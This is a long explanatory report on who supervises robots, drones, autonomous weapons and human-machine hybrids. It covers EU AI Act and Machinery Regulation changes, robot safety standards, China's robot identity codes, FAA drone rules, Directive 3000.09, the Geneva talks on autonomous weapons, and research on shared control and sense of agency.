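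In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The official text, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. It also changes how the Act applies to machinery.

| Type of high-risk AI | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruiting or evaluating workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
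| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, directly under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

Section A of the AI Act's Annex I lists products whose high-risk AI must comply with the Act directly. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect certain parts of the Act. These parts include the section containing Article 14 and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

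That list leaves out Article 26, which contains the employer's duty to assign a competent overseer. A manufacturer will therefore have to build a high-risk robot that a competent person can oversee, but the employer may have no explicit duty to assign that person. National workplace safety law may fill the gap. Even so, the result is odd, because a firm that uses AI to rank job applicants will have an explicit duty to assign a competent overseer.

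It's also unclear how many robots will count as high-risk. A robot counts only if its AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. How these systems are treated is the most important part of the change for machinery, according to *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, a trade publication from the IoT M2M Council.

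A manufacturer could put a conventional safety controller underneath a learned model and argue that the model performs no safety function. That argument is harder to make under the Omnibus, because AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health or safety. A model that decides how sharply to turn while a resident holds the robot's arm seems to meet that test. But the AI would be high-risk only if the robot also needed an outside assessment.

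### The employer has the floor, the manufacturer has the software

In a warehouse, the employer decides where a robot works, who may walk there and when to take the robot out of service. The manufacturer determines how the robot behaves. Usually a third firm, called an integrator, installs the robot, connects it to the site's other equipment and sets its routes and limits.

The supervisors depend on one another for information. Under the European Union's regulation, the instructions for an autonomous mobile machine must describe its intended working areas and danger zones. An employer can keep people out of a danger zone only if that description is accurate, and it may become inaccurate if the employer narrows an aisle or the manufacturer changes the software.

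The regulation deals with part of this through the term *substantial modification*, which means a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk serious enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A warehouse that retrains its robots' model could take on these duties. An update that the manufacturer planned doesn't meet the definition, so the rule probably wouldn't have covered the update that altered the care home robot's turns.

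The division between site and robot is also becoming less clear. Fort Robotics, an American company, makes controllers that combine data from several sources, including sensors mounted around the workspace, so that a humanoid can respond to a person's location and pose. Its chief executive says in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that this information has to be reliable enough for the robot to use in safety decisions. An employer can therefore change the robot's behaviour without touching it, for example by moving a shelf in front of a sensor.

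The employer still seems the right one to appoint the supervisor, because only it has people on site and can tell them to stop work. It should name a supervisor for each shift and state in writing that she may stop a robot without asking permission. Its contract with the manufacturer and the integrator should require them to tell the employer before they change how the robot moves, because otherwise the supervisor's training will be out of date.

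### Standards written for robots behind fences

Factories long avoided most of these problems by fencing robots off. The robot stood in one place, people stayed outside the fence, and opening the gate stopped the machine. Whoever controlled the gate needed to know only whether anyone was inside, and didn't have to predict what the robot would do next. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards were designed for "static, isolated machines" and overlook risks such as loss of balance and untrained users.

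The gap for humanoids at work is easy to see in the scope of three standards, which BSI, the British standards body, compares:

- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation, but not the risks of moving around.
- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, but excludes machines that have to balance actively.
- ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but not in industrial settings.

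None of these standards fits a humanoid carrying boxes in a warehouse, because it is an industrial robot that moves around and balances. The international standards body ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can change a great deal. Publication is due in about mid-2028, and a European version is also planned.

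The new standard won't help the care home, because it covers only industrial environments. According to DIN, the German standards body, it also excludes the hazards of some dangerous work, including explosive atmospheres, underground use and loads such as acids or molten metal. Yet Noble Machines, which makes a two-legged robot for mines, factories and construction sites, argues in the article carried by Mint that taking over hazardous jobs may be a humanoid's greatest safety benefit. The company may be right, but some of those jobs will need a separate safety case.

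For now, keeping robots behind a barrier is reasonable where the work allows it. Agility's humanoids work behind Plexiglas at a car-parts factory. Another option is to use less dangerous robots. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots that push hospital carts, says they move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. Either approach relies less on the supervisor, which helps because people are bad at watching for rare events.

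### China's identity codes and proposed ethics standard

China is trying to write rules for humanoids as a category of their own. On 28 February 2026 a technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a framework for standards on humanoids and embodied AI, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped to write it. The framework has six parts:

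- common foundations;
- brain-like and intelligent computing;
- limbs and components;
- complete machines and systems;
- applications;
- safety and ethics.

Such a framework organises standards that still have to be written. In August the ministry published a draft guide calling for at least 100 key standards by 2028, Xinhua reported.

On 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. According to Global Times (2026), it would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. The whole time a robot is running, it would have to make clear that it is a machine. It would need the user's explicit agreement before any intimate touching, and users could end its emotional mode with a single press. The standard would also bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence.

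The privacy rules would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and deletion of data within set time limits. In a care home, these rules could matter as much as a stop button. A robot that enters bedrooms and bathrooms would presumably have to protect residents' privacy when using its cameras, and its operator couldn't keep the recordings indefinitely.

This is an early proposal. The comment period, from 3 to 9 December, covered the plan to write the standard, not a finished draft, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The ministry also proposed eight other mandatory standards at the same time, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. Published summaries don't specify whether an operator would have to assign someone to watch its robots, or how quickly that person would need to be able to act.

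Each robot would also need a unique, tamper-proof identifier. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a system already in use in China. Since May, a specification has required a 29-digit code for every humanoid sold or used in the country, under the slogan "no code, no market access". By late May, more than 100 companies had given codes to over 28,000 robots. The specification also requires manufacturers to recall robots with common defects and bans the resale of scrapped ones.

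In November the ministry published draft rules that would extend identity codes to all kinds of robots, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026).

In 聯合新聞網's *中國2.8萬台機器人拿到「身分證」 出廠到報廢全鏈條管理*, an official says one reason for the codes was that nobody could clearly divide responsibility after software upgrades and accidents. A code partly helps with this. After the fall in the corridor, an investigator could immediately identify the robot's manufacturer and model and find other robots of the same type.

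The 29 digits of the identity code show the country, company, product model and individual machine, but not which version of the controlling model was running that night. The code alone therefore won't establish who was responsible. A registry would also need a dated record of every update, and preferably of who was supervising the robot at the time. China's platform covers use and maintenance, so it could hold such records.

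### Delivery robots on the pavement

A pavement has no employer to control it, but a city can take on part of that role by issuing permits.

San Francisco passed a cautious ordinance on testing delivery robots in December 2017. It allowed three robots per company and nine in the whole city. The robots could travel at no more than 3 mph (5 km/h) on wide pavements in industrial districts, and a human operator had to stay within 30 feet (9 m).

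Under the last condition, the robot has a real supervisor, who can see its surroundings and pull it out of the way of a wheelchair. She needs about six seconds to reach a robot 9 m away at 1.6 m per second, the walking speed that safety standards assume. That is far quicker than sending a technician across town but too slow to prevent a collision, so the robot still has to stop for people by itself.

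Requiring a worker beside nearly every robot is also expensive, because the company saves little or no labour. The condition makes sense for a trial but would prevent most commercial services. A city that drops it should replace it. The city could require each robot to display a phone number that a person answers, set a deadline for removing stranded robots, and cap the fleet until the company has shown that it meets the deadline. The power to withdraw the permit would give the company a reason to comply.

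### A humanoid in the living room

A home usually has no employer to supervise a robot and no permit to govern its use. Ingold (2026) reports in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that Figure began testing its third-generation humanoid in real homes in late 2025, and that the Chinese company Unitree sells a home-capable robot for $4,900.

Ingold finds that no single US agency has authority over all the risks. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission has no mandatory standard for consumer robots that use AI, and its methods are designed for products that change little after they leave the factory. Privacy law is also fragmented. Illinois, for instance, requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, which is hard to do when a guest walks into a home with a robot.

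European law may also do little to ensure that home robots are supervised. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under certain electrical or radio equipment rules. If a humanoid that does the laundry counts as such an appliance, it won't need the regulation's supervisory function. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the owner has no duties under Article 26.

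The maker's terms then matter a great deal. Employees of 1X can steer its NEO humanoid remotely. When the company opened orders in October 2025, it said employees could take over only with the owner's approval. It also said that owners could put parts of the home off limits and that software could blur people in the video.

These limits protect the owner's privacy reasonably well if they work as described, though her approval doesn't cover her guests. Blurring also reduces safety, because an operator who sees a blurred figure may miss that a child is about to grab the robot's hand. A better compromise might be to blur faces but leave arms, legs and posture visible.

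During a session, the employee is the person best able to act, subject to the delay on the connection. For the rest of the day the job falls to the owner, who can seldom meet the four conditions:

1. She has little information. She can see the robot if she is in the room, but she can't tell what the last update changed or what the robot will do next.
2. She often can't act in time. Much of the appeal of a household robot is that it works while she is out or asleep. An older owner may be unable to reach the stop button even when she is beside it.
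3. She has authority over the robot in her own home, but not over its software. She may be able to switch it off without being able to refuse an update.
4. She can't properly answer for the result, since she can't explain a movement that a model in a data centre chose. A court might still hold her responsible for ignoring a warning.

A healthy adult who stays in the room with a slow, light robot may come close to meeting them, but the owner of a heavy humanoid that looks after a parent with dementia does not.

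Ingold suggests regulating robots by physical capability and setting. Delivery robots would count as moderate risk, household robots with arms as high risk, and humanoids in elder care or child care as the highest risk. He also wants to borrow a method from US medical device regulation, in which a manufacturer gets approval in advance for certain types of software change. A change in how a robot turns while supporting a person could require a new check, while a new voice would not. He concedes that some lines between tiers would seem arbitrary, that the checks would cost money and that new federal rules are unlikely soon.

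### Matching the oversight to the task

A single robot may need different kinds of oversight in the same hour. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish four modes of oversight and match them to a task's complexity, its risk and the consequences of an error. They wrote about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, but the last column of this table applies the scheme to the care home.

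| Mode | Human role | Example in infrastructure | Possible use in the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds | Keeping balance; stopping before a collision |
| On the loop | Watches and can override | Predictive maintenance | Carrying laundry along a corridor |
| In the loop | Must approve the action | Restoring service after a failure | Lifting a resident out of bed |
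| In command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Managing a crisis | Deciding which tasks, rooms and hours the robot may have |

Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as complementary, so a system may switch between them or use several at once. For example, a nurse could approve a walk to the bathroom, which would then continue under an automatic limit on turning speed, with a staff member close by. They also accept that stress and too many alerts impair human judgement, so more human involvement doesn't always make a system safer.

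Their proposal is conceptual, and they don't test whether operators can switch modes smoothly, which could be difficult. A nurse who has ignored the laundry robot for three hours may not notice that it has started a task that needs her approval, unless the robot stops and waits for her. Somebody also has to classify the tasks by risk, which can depend on the situation. Moving a trolley of towels is low-risk in an empty corridor but riskier when a resident with a walking frame is coming the other way.

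The command mode may be the most useful for private homes, because it doesn't require the owner to react within seconds. She can decide that the robot stays out of the bathroom, never handles boiling water, moves only when an adult is at home and installs updates only after showing her what will change. The manufacturer would have to build in those limits so that the controlling model can't override them, and a remote operator would have to obey them too.

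## Who is responsible for supervising drones and armed robots?

The owner of a household robot can set its limits in advance and still walk over to switch it off. The supervisor of a drone several kilometres away can't reach it, so she depends on a radio link and the limits she set before take-off. This dependence is a much more serious problem with an armed drone than with a delivery drone.

### From a pilot to a company

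In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has regulated commercial drones under Part 107 since 2016. A certified remote pilot must generally keep the drone in sight and is responsible for following the rules, as National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains. A company that wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight usually needs individual permission. Participants in the first phase of BEYOND, an FAA test programme, made more than 48,000 such flights, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*.

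In August 2025 the FAA proposed another rule, Part 108, which would allow routine low-altitude flights beyond the operator's sight. The rule wasn't final on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the text since 10 July, and the statutory deadline was 7 December.

The proposal would shift responsibility from the pilot to the organisation. A company would need a permit or a certificate, depending on the scale and risk of its flights, and would be responsible for maintenance, safety management and oversight. It would also have to appoint an *operations supervisor*, responsible for the company's flights as a whole, and a *flight coordinator*, who would oversee the drones in the air and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, but the company would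 have to train them. The drones would largely fly themselves, so a coordinator would give simple commands instead of steering.

This makes sense, because a crash may result from poor maintenance, a bad update or too few staff, none of which a single pilot can control. But a pilot watching one drone can see what it is doing and knows it is her job to act. A coordinator may be watching dozens of drones on a map, and the experienced pilots who supervised simulated fleets lost much of their awareness of individual drones with only ten to supervise. The number of drones each coordinator oversees will therefore matter more than her job title.

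In some situations, the proposal would also free drones from having to yield to crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. That would put more of the burden of avoiding a collision on the pilot of a small plane or helicopter, who may be unable to see the drone.

### What a drone's number plate shows

Most drones in the United States must broadcast *Remote ID*, which an FAA spokesperson quoted in The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country* likens to "a digital license plate". A drone with the equipment built in sends out several items over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth:

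- its serial number, or a temporary session number;
- its position, altitude and velocity;
- the position and altitude of its control station;
- the time, and whether it is in an emergency.

A drone with an add-on module transmits its take-off point instead of the position of its control station. Anyone within range can read the broadcast with a phone app, but it doesn't include the owner's name. The FAA can match the ID number in the broadcast to a registered owner and share the result with the police.

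The broadcast works well for a hobbyist in a park, because the control station's position is also the position of the person flying the drone. For a delivery drone, the position may lead only to an office. The broadcast doesn't show whether a coordinator is watching, how many other drones she has, or whether a person or a program chose the route. Someone with a drone over their garden can get its serial number but has nobody to call. China's identity codes for humanoid robots leave a similar gap. Drone companies could close theirs by logging who was on duty, so that investigators could match the log to the time in the broadcast.

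Remote ID also works only if operators cooperate. A person planning an attack can disable it, and armed forces have good reasons not to reveal their operators' locations.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on armed robots is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also covers *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Some homing missiles are semi-autonomous.

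The directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve every strike. People can exercise that judgement before launch, for example by choosing where to send a weapon. The Department of Defense says that those who authorise, direct or operate one must use appropriate care. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first use in the field.

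Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't specify what level of judgement is "appropriate" or who decides. One reason for the vagueness is that a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea needs less human judgement per shot than a drone searching a town. But without clearer criteria for each case, the officials who want a weapon may set the standard for it.

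A new version is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text since. Senator Gallego (2026) had questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks. He was particularly concerned that American troops could be attacked by their own weapons, and that foreign adversaries could trigger such attacks by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

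A Senate committee wants to write the "appropriate levels" requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would prevent a defence secretary from deleting the phrase but wouldn't by itself settle what it means.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning for less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't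 select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers future systems. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't guarantee that a human will always be in the loop for these decisions.

It is also uncertain who will monitor these systems once they are in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. Still, monitoring is easier to build in during development than to add later. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about responsible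 AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### Control, and the Red Cross's limits

Many diplomats want a stronger phrase, "meaningful human control". Forty-two states advocated it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain's policy is "appropriate human oversight", but its defence ministry also uses "meaningful human control", so a country's position isn't always clear from the words it uses.

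Judgement differs from control in practice because a commander can exercise judgement and then launch a weapon she can no longer influence. Control implies that she can still intervene, or at least that she has restricted the weapon tightly enough to foresee what it will do. Diplomats have not agreed on a definition of control, and philosophers who have tried to define it are mostly concerned with who deserves the blame.

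The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has made the idea more concrete. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. For the rest, its position since 2021 has been that states should agree on several limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
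- **Duration, area and scale:** small enough for a person to judge each attack.
- **Situation:** only places without civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The area limit can determine whether a weapon is merely inaccurate or indiscriminate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone's software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with 20 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles, it would flag 19 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, so about one in six of its targets would be wrong. If the commander extended the area to include a town with another 3,600 civilian vehicles but no more tanks, the software would flag the same 19 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles, so about two thirds of its targets would be wrong.

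### What the Geneva conference decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. By then, a group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument, but not on whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

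Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

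The compromise gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) described the result as putting off the decision.

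Nakamitsu has a point, because the group now has to draft an instrument, not just discuss one. But the states that objected in November can object again in 2028. The ICRC said 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. Such a treaty could come sooner and contain stricter rules, but it wouldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

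The existing laws of war apply in the meantime. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use.

### A swarm with three instructions

Suppose a commander sends 40 armed drones into a valley 5 km long and 4 km wide. She orders them to attack tanks there for the next 30 minutes. The drones spread out, share what their cameras detect, and attack any object that resembles a tank closely enough.

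Software divides the targets among the drones. Say drone A could reach the first tank in 40 seconds and the second in 50, while drone B would need 45 and 90. Sending A, the nearer drone, to the first tank would leave B with the second, and the attack would take 90 seconds. Swapping the targets would cut that to 50. The software picks the faster plan and recalculates whenever a drone finds another tank or crashes. No person chooses the pairings, and with 40 drones nobody could keep up with the changes.

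| Decision | Who makes it | What a person can change after launch, if the link works |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack, and the area, time and target type | Commander | She can shrink the area, shorten the time or recall the swarm |
| Whether a particular object is a tank | Software | She can reject it, if she receives an image and looks in time |
| Which drone attacks which tank | Software | She can remove a tank from the list, and the software reassigns its drone |
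| The moment of the strike | Software on the drone | She may be able to abort, depending on the design and the seconds left |

The commander has made the most important choices, but she doesn't know which vehicles the swarm will hit, or when. Under the American definitions this swarm is autonomous, because she has selected only a type of target. If she had picked a particular column of tanks from a surveillance image, the swarm might count as semi-autonomous, depending on how specific a "specific target group" has to be.

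A swarm is also hard to assess one drone at a time, because an inspector could find each drone acceptable and miss a fault in the software that assigns their tasks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right for a swarm, because the shared software can send every drone to the wrong place.

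The right-hand column of the table is less reassuring than it looks. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 18 seconds. If six drones start their final approach together, the commander has three seconds to check each target, even if the design still lets her abort.

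### When jamming cuts the link

If the enemy jams the radio link, everything in that column is lost. Only the limits the commander set beforehand and the rule the designers chose for a lost connection still apply. A care home robot can often stand still when its connection drops, but an armed drone has no equally good default.

1. **It breaks off.** The drone returns or lands without exploding. This is the safest rule for civilians, but the enemy can then stop the attack with a jammer.
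2. **It attacks only targets that a person has already selected.** The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 set this rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. In the valley, where the commander selected only a type, the drones would have to break off unless she had confirmed particular tanks before the jamming began.
3. **It continues until its time runs out.** Jamming no longer protects the enemy's tanks, but nobody can call the drones back if a school bus appears or the enemy surrenders.

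The time limit matters a great deal under the third rule. A bus at 40 km/h covers 20 km in half an hour, four times the length of the valley, so roads that were empty at launch may be full of refugees by the end. In five minutes the bus covers about 3.3 km, so the commander's last view of the valley is still of some use.

A time limit is also more dependable than a geographic boundary. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as communications, so a drone may leave its area without its software detecting the error, but its onboard timer will keep running. A swarm that is allowed to continue without a link should therefore have a short time limit, even if its area is small.

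### Does war leave time for a supervisor?

The military case for autonomy rests partly on speed. According to the Pentagon's revised doctrine, the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Autonomy also helps against jamming, because a drone that needs constant instructions is useless without a link. In addition, an army can build cheap drones faster than it can train people to fly each one. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

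The Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with initial capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems at scale, with no mention of supervising them.

Critics reply that acting faster also leaves less time to notice a mistake, especially if both sides use autonomous weapons. They doubt that software can weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which depends on more than recognising a tank. They also expect the technology to spread, and Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says criminal groups and individuals can already buy or build autonomous weapons. The doctrine also says that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", but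 it leaves others to write the ethical guidelines.

The argument from speed is strongest for defence against missiles, where a person may have only seconds and the target is plainly a weapon. It is much weaker for the attack on the valley, because the commander may have had hours to choose the area, the time and the target type, and the pace of war doesn't prevent her from choosing narrower ones. The argument from jamming holds for the last few hundred metres towards a tank that a person has already picked out. It doesn't justify letting a drone search for new targets for half an hour after losing contact, and it is hardest to accept when the targets are people, who can surrender or turn out to be civilians.

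Keeping a person in control isn't enough to protect civilians either, because a commander can still hit them, carelessly or deliberately, with a weapon she controls completely. Drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, which under the American definition means a person selects their targets.

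## Who is in control when a person and a machine act together?

A human-machine hybrid is hard to supervise from the inside. A drone's commander can judge the drone's behaviour from outside, but a person with a powered arm supervises a machine that helps produce her own movements. If she drops a cup, she may be unable to tell whether she relaxed her grip, the software misread her muscle signals, or the software opened the hand by itself.

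### Blending two commands

Shared control often uses a weighted average:

u = αh + (1 − α)m

Here h is the person's command, m is the machine's command, u is the resulting movement, and α is the person's share of control, between 0 and 1. The person has full control when α = 1, and the machine does when α = 0. Many robotics papers use α for the machine's share instead, so a higher α in those papers means the person has less control.

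Suppose a woman steers a robot arm with a joystick, assisted by software. A glass of water stands ahead of the arm to the left, a hot kettle ahead to the right, and a vase between them. She wants the glass, but the software predicts that she wants the kettle. Her command would move the arm forward at 10 cm per second and left at 10 cm per second. The software's command would move it forward and right at those same speeds.

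| Her share (α) | Sideways movement | Where the arm heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 cm per second to the left | Between the glass and the vase |
| 0.5 | None | Straight at the vase |
| 0.3 | 4 cm per second to the right | Between the vase and the kettle |

If she and the machine have equal shares of control, the arm hits the vase, which neither was steering towards. If her share is 0.3, she needs a sideways command of more than 23 cm per second to override the machine, so she can never do so with a joystick that allows only 10. If she lets go, the arm still moves towards the kettle at 70% of the speed the machine commands.

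She therefore needs to be able to stop the arm without going through the formula. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) built this into the robot arm they used in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. The blend affected only the arm's direction, and the arm moved only while the user was working the joystick. Users could stop it by letting go of the joystick, whatever their share of control, which probably protects them better than a slightly higher α would.

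### Who sets the share, and who can see it?

The designer usually sets how control is divided, with a rule that gives the machine a larger share as its confidence in its guess about what the user wants rises. This works well when the guess is right. When the machine is confident but wrong, the rule takes control away from the user just as she needs to correct it, and she may not know what it has guessed.

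Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested whether it helps to show users the software's guess about their goal. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a game controller to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The software either hid its guess or revealed it in one of four ways, on a screen or through headphones. With all four, the guess matched the user's real goal more of the time and changed less often than when it was hidden.

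Listing every possible object with a confidence score brought no reliable gain beyond that of a simple box around the guessed object. In the cluttered recycling task, only 16% of participants preferred the list, compared with 48% for the box. Several people found spoken updates hard to follow while steering. The participants came from a university campus, and Belsare and colleagues have not yet tested users with motor impairments, some of whom may find it hard to look back and forth between an arm and a screen. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes replacing the screen with arm movements that reveal the arm's goal, for example whether it is reaching for a tissue or a cup when both lie in the same direction.

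A person who can see the machine's guess may still be unable to change its share of control. Collier and colleagues gave 24 people a dial for adjusting that share. The dial started at the halfway point, and the average setting stayed at or near halfway in 53.6% of 192 trials. In two thirds of the trials, participants didn't change the setting during the task. The researchers acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people and that using the dial while steering may have taken too much effort. Whoever chooses the default therefore has much of the power over how control is shared, even when the user can change the setting.

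Small changes are also hard to feel. Most participants judged two settings equal when they differed by 0.1. A manufacturer could reduce a user's share from 0.5 to 0.4 in a software update, and the user might never notice.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action the *sense of agency*. They can ask people to rate it, or measure it indirectly through *intentional binding*, people's tendency to perceive the time between an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect.

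Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method in a flight simulation where participants changed a plane's heading to avoid a conflict, at four levels of automation. As automation increased, participants perceived a longer gap between pressing the button and learning that the manoeuvre had worked, according to the review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*. Another review, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describes an experiment in which a computer helped people point a mouse. Binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly at the medium and high levels. Collier and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their robot arm. When the machine had a larger share of control, the arm took shorter paths but users felt less in control.

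But a computer's help can also increase a person's feeling of control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students steer a dot into a square with two keys. In half the trials, the computer secretly ignored many of the key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. Students felt more in control with this help when the dot responded 400 or 700 milliseconds after a key press. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, the help made no difference.

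This is probably because people judge their control by the result when they can't easily trace what each command did. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) further supports this. Participants also steered a dot, this time to a target whose colour changed unpredictably, and the colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success or a failure. They reported more control after successes, although the steering had been almost identical.

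The sense of agency is therefore poor evidence of who caused a movement. A user may feel in charge of an arm that is overriding her commands, or blame the arm for her own mistake. The feeling still matters for her wellbeing and may affect whether she keeps using the device. To find out who caused an accident, an investigator would need a record of h, m, α and u at each moment.

A person's sense of agency also depends on who programs or steers the machine. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 young adults to imagine four kinds of household robot. Having a third party program or steer the robot lowered their expected sense of agency by about 2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.9 for a robot that acted autonomously. A robot that worked by itself but had learned from its owner's demonstrations scored relatively well. This was a small survey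 about hypothetical robots, but it suggests people mind a machine's independence less if they have set its rules themselves.

### When software infers a goal from the brain

A *brain-computer interface* turns brain signals into commands. The machine partly determines even the person's own command, because a program called a decoder has to estimate it from a noisy signal. A second program may then infer the goal behind the command and help the person reach it.

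Johannes Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested this combination at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Four people wore an EEG cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. One was paralysed from the waist down and the others had no motor impairment, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). They moved a cursor to eight targets and, in a second task, steered a robot arm to move four blocks to marked places.

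According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, participants without paralysis hit targets 2.1 times as fast with the AI copilot as without it, and the paralysed participant hit them 3.9 times as fast. With the copilot, he moved all the blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task he couldn't complete without it.

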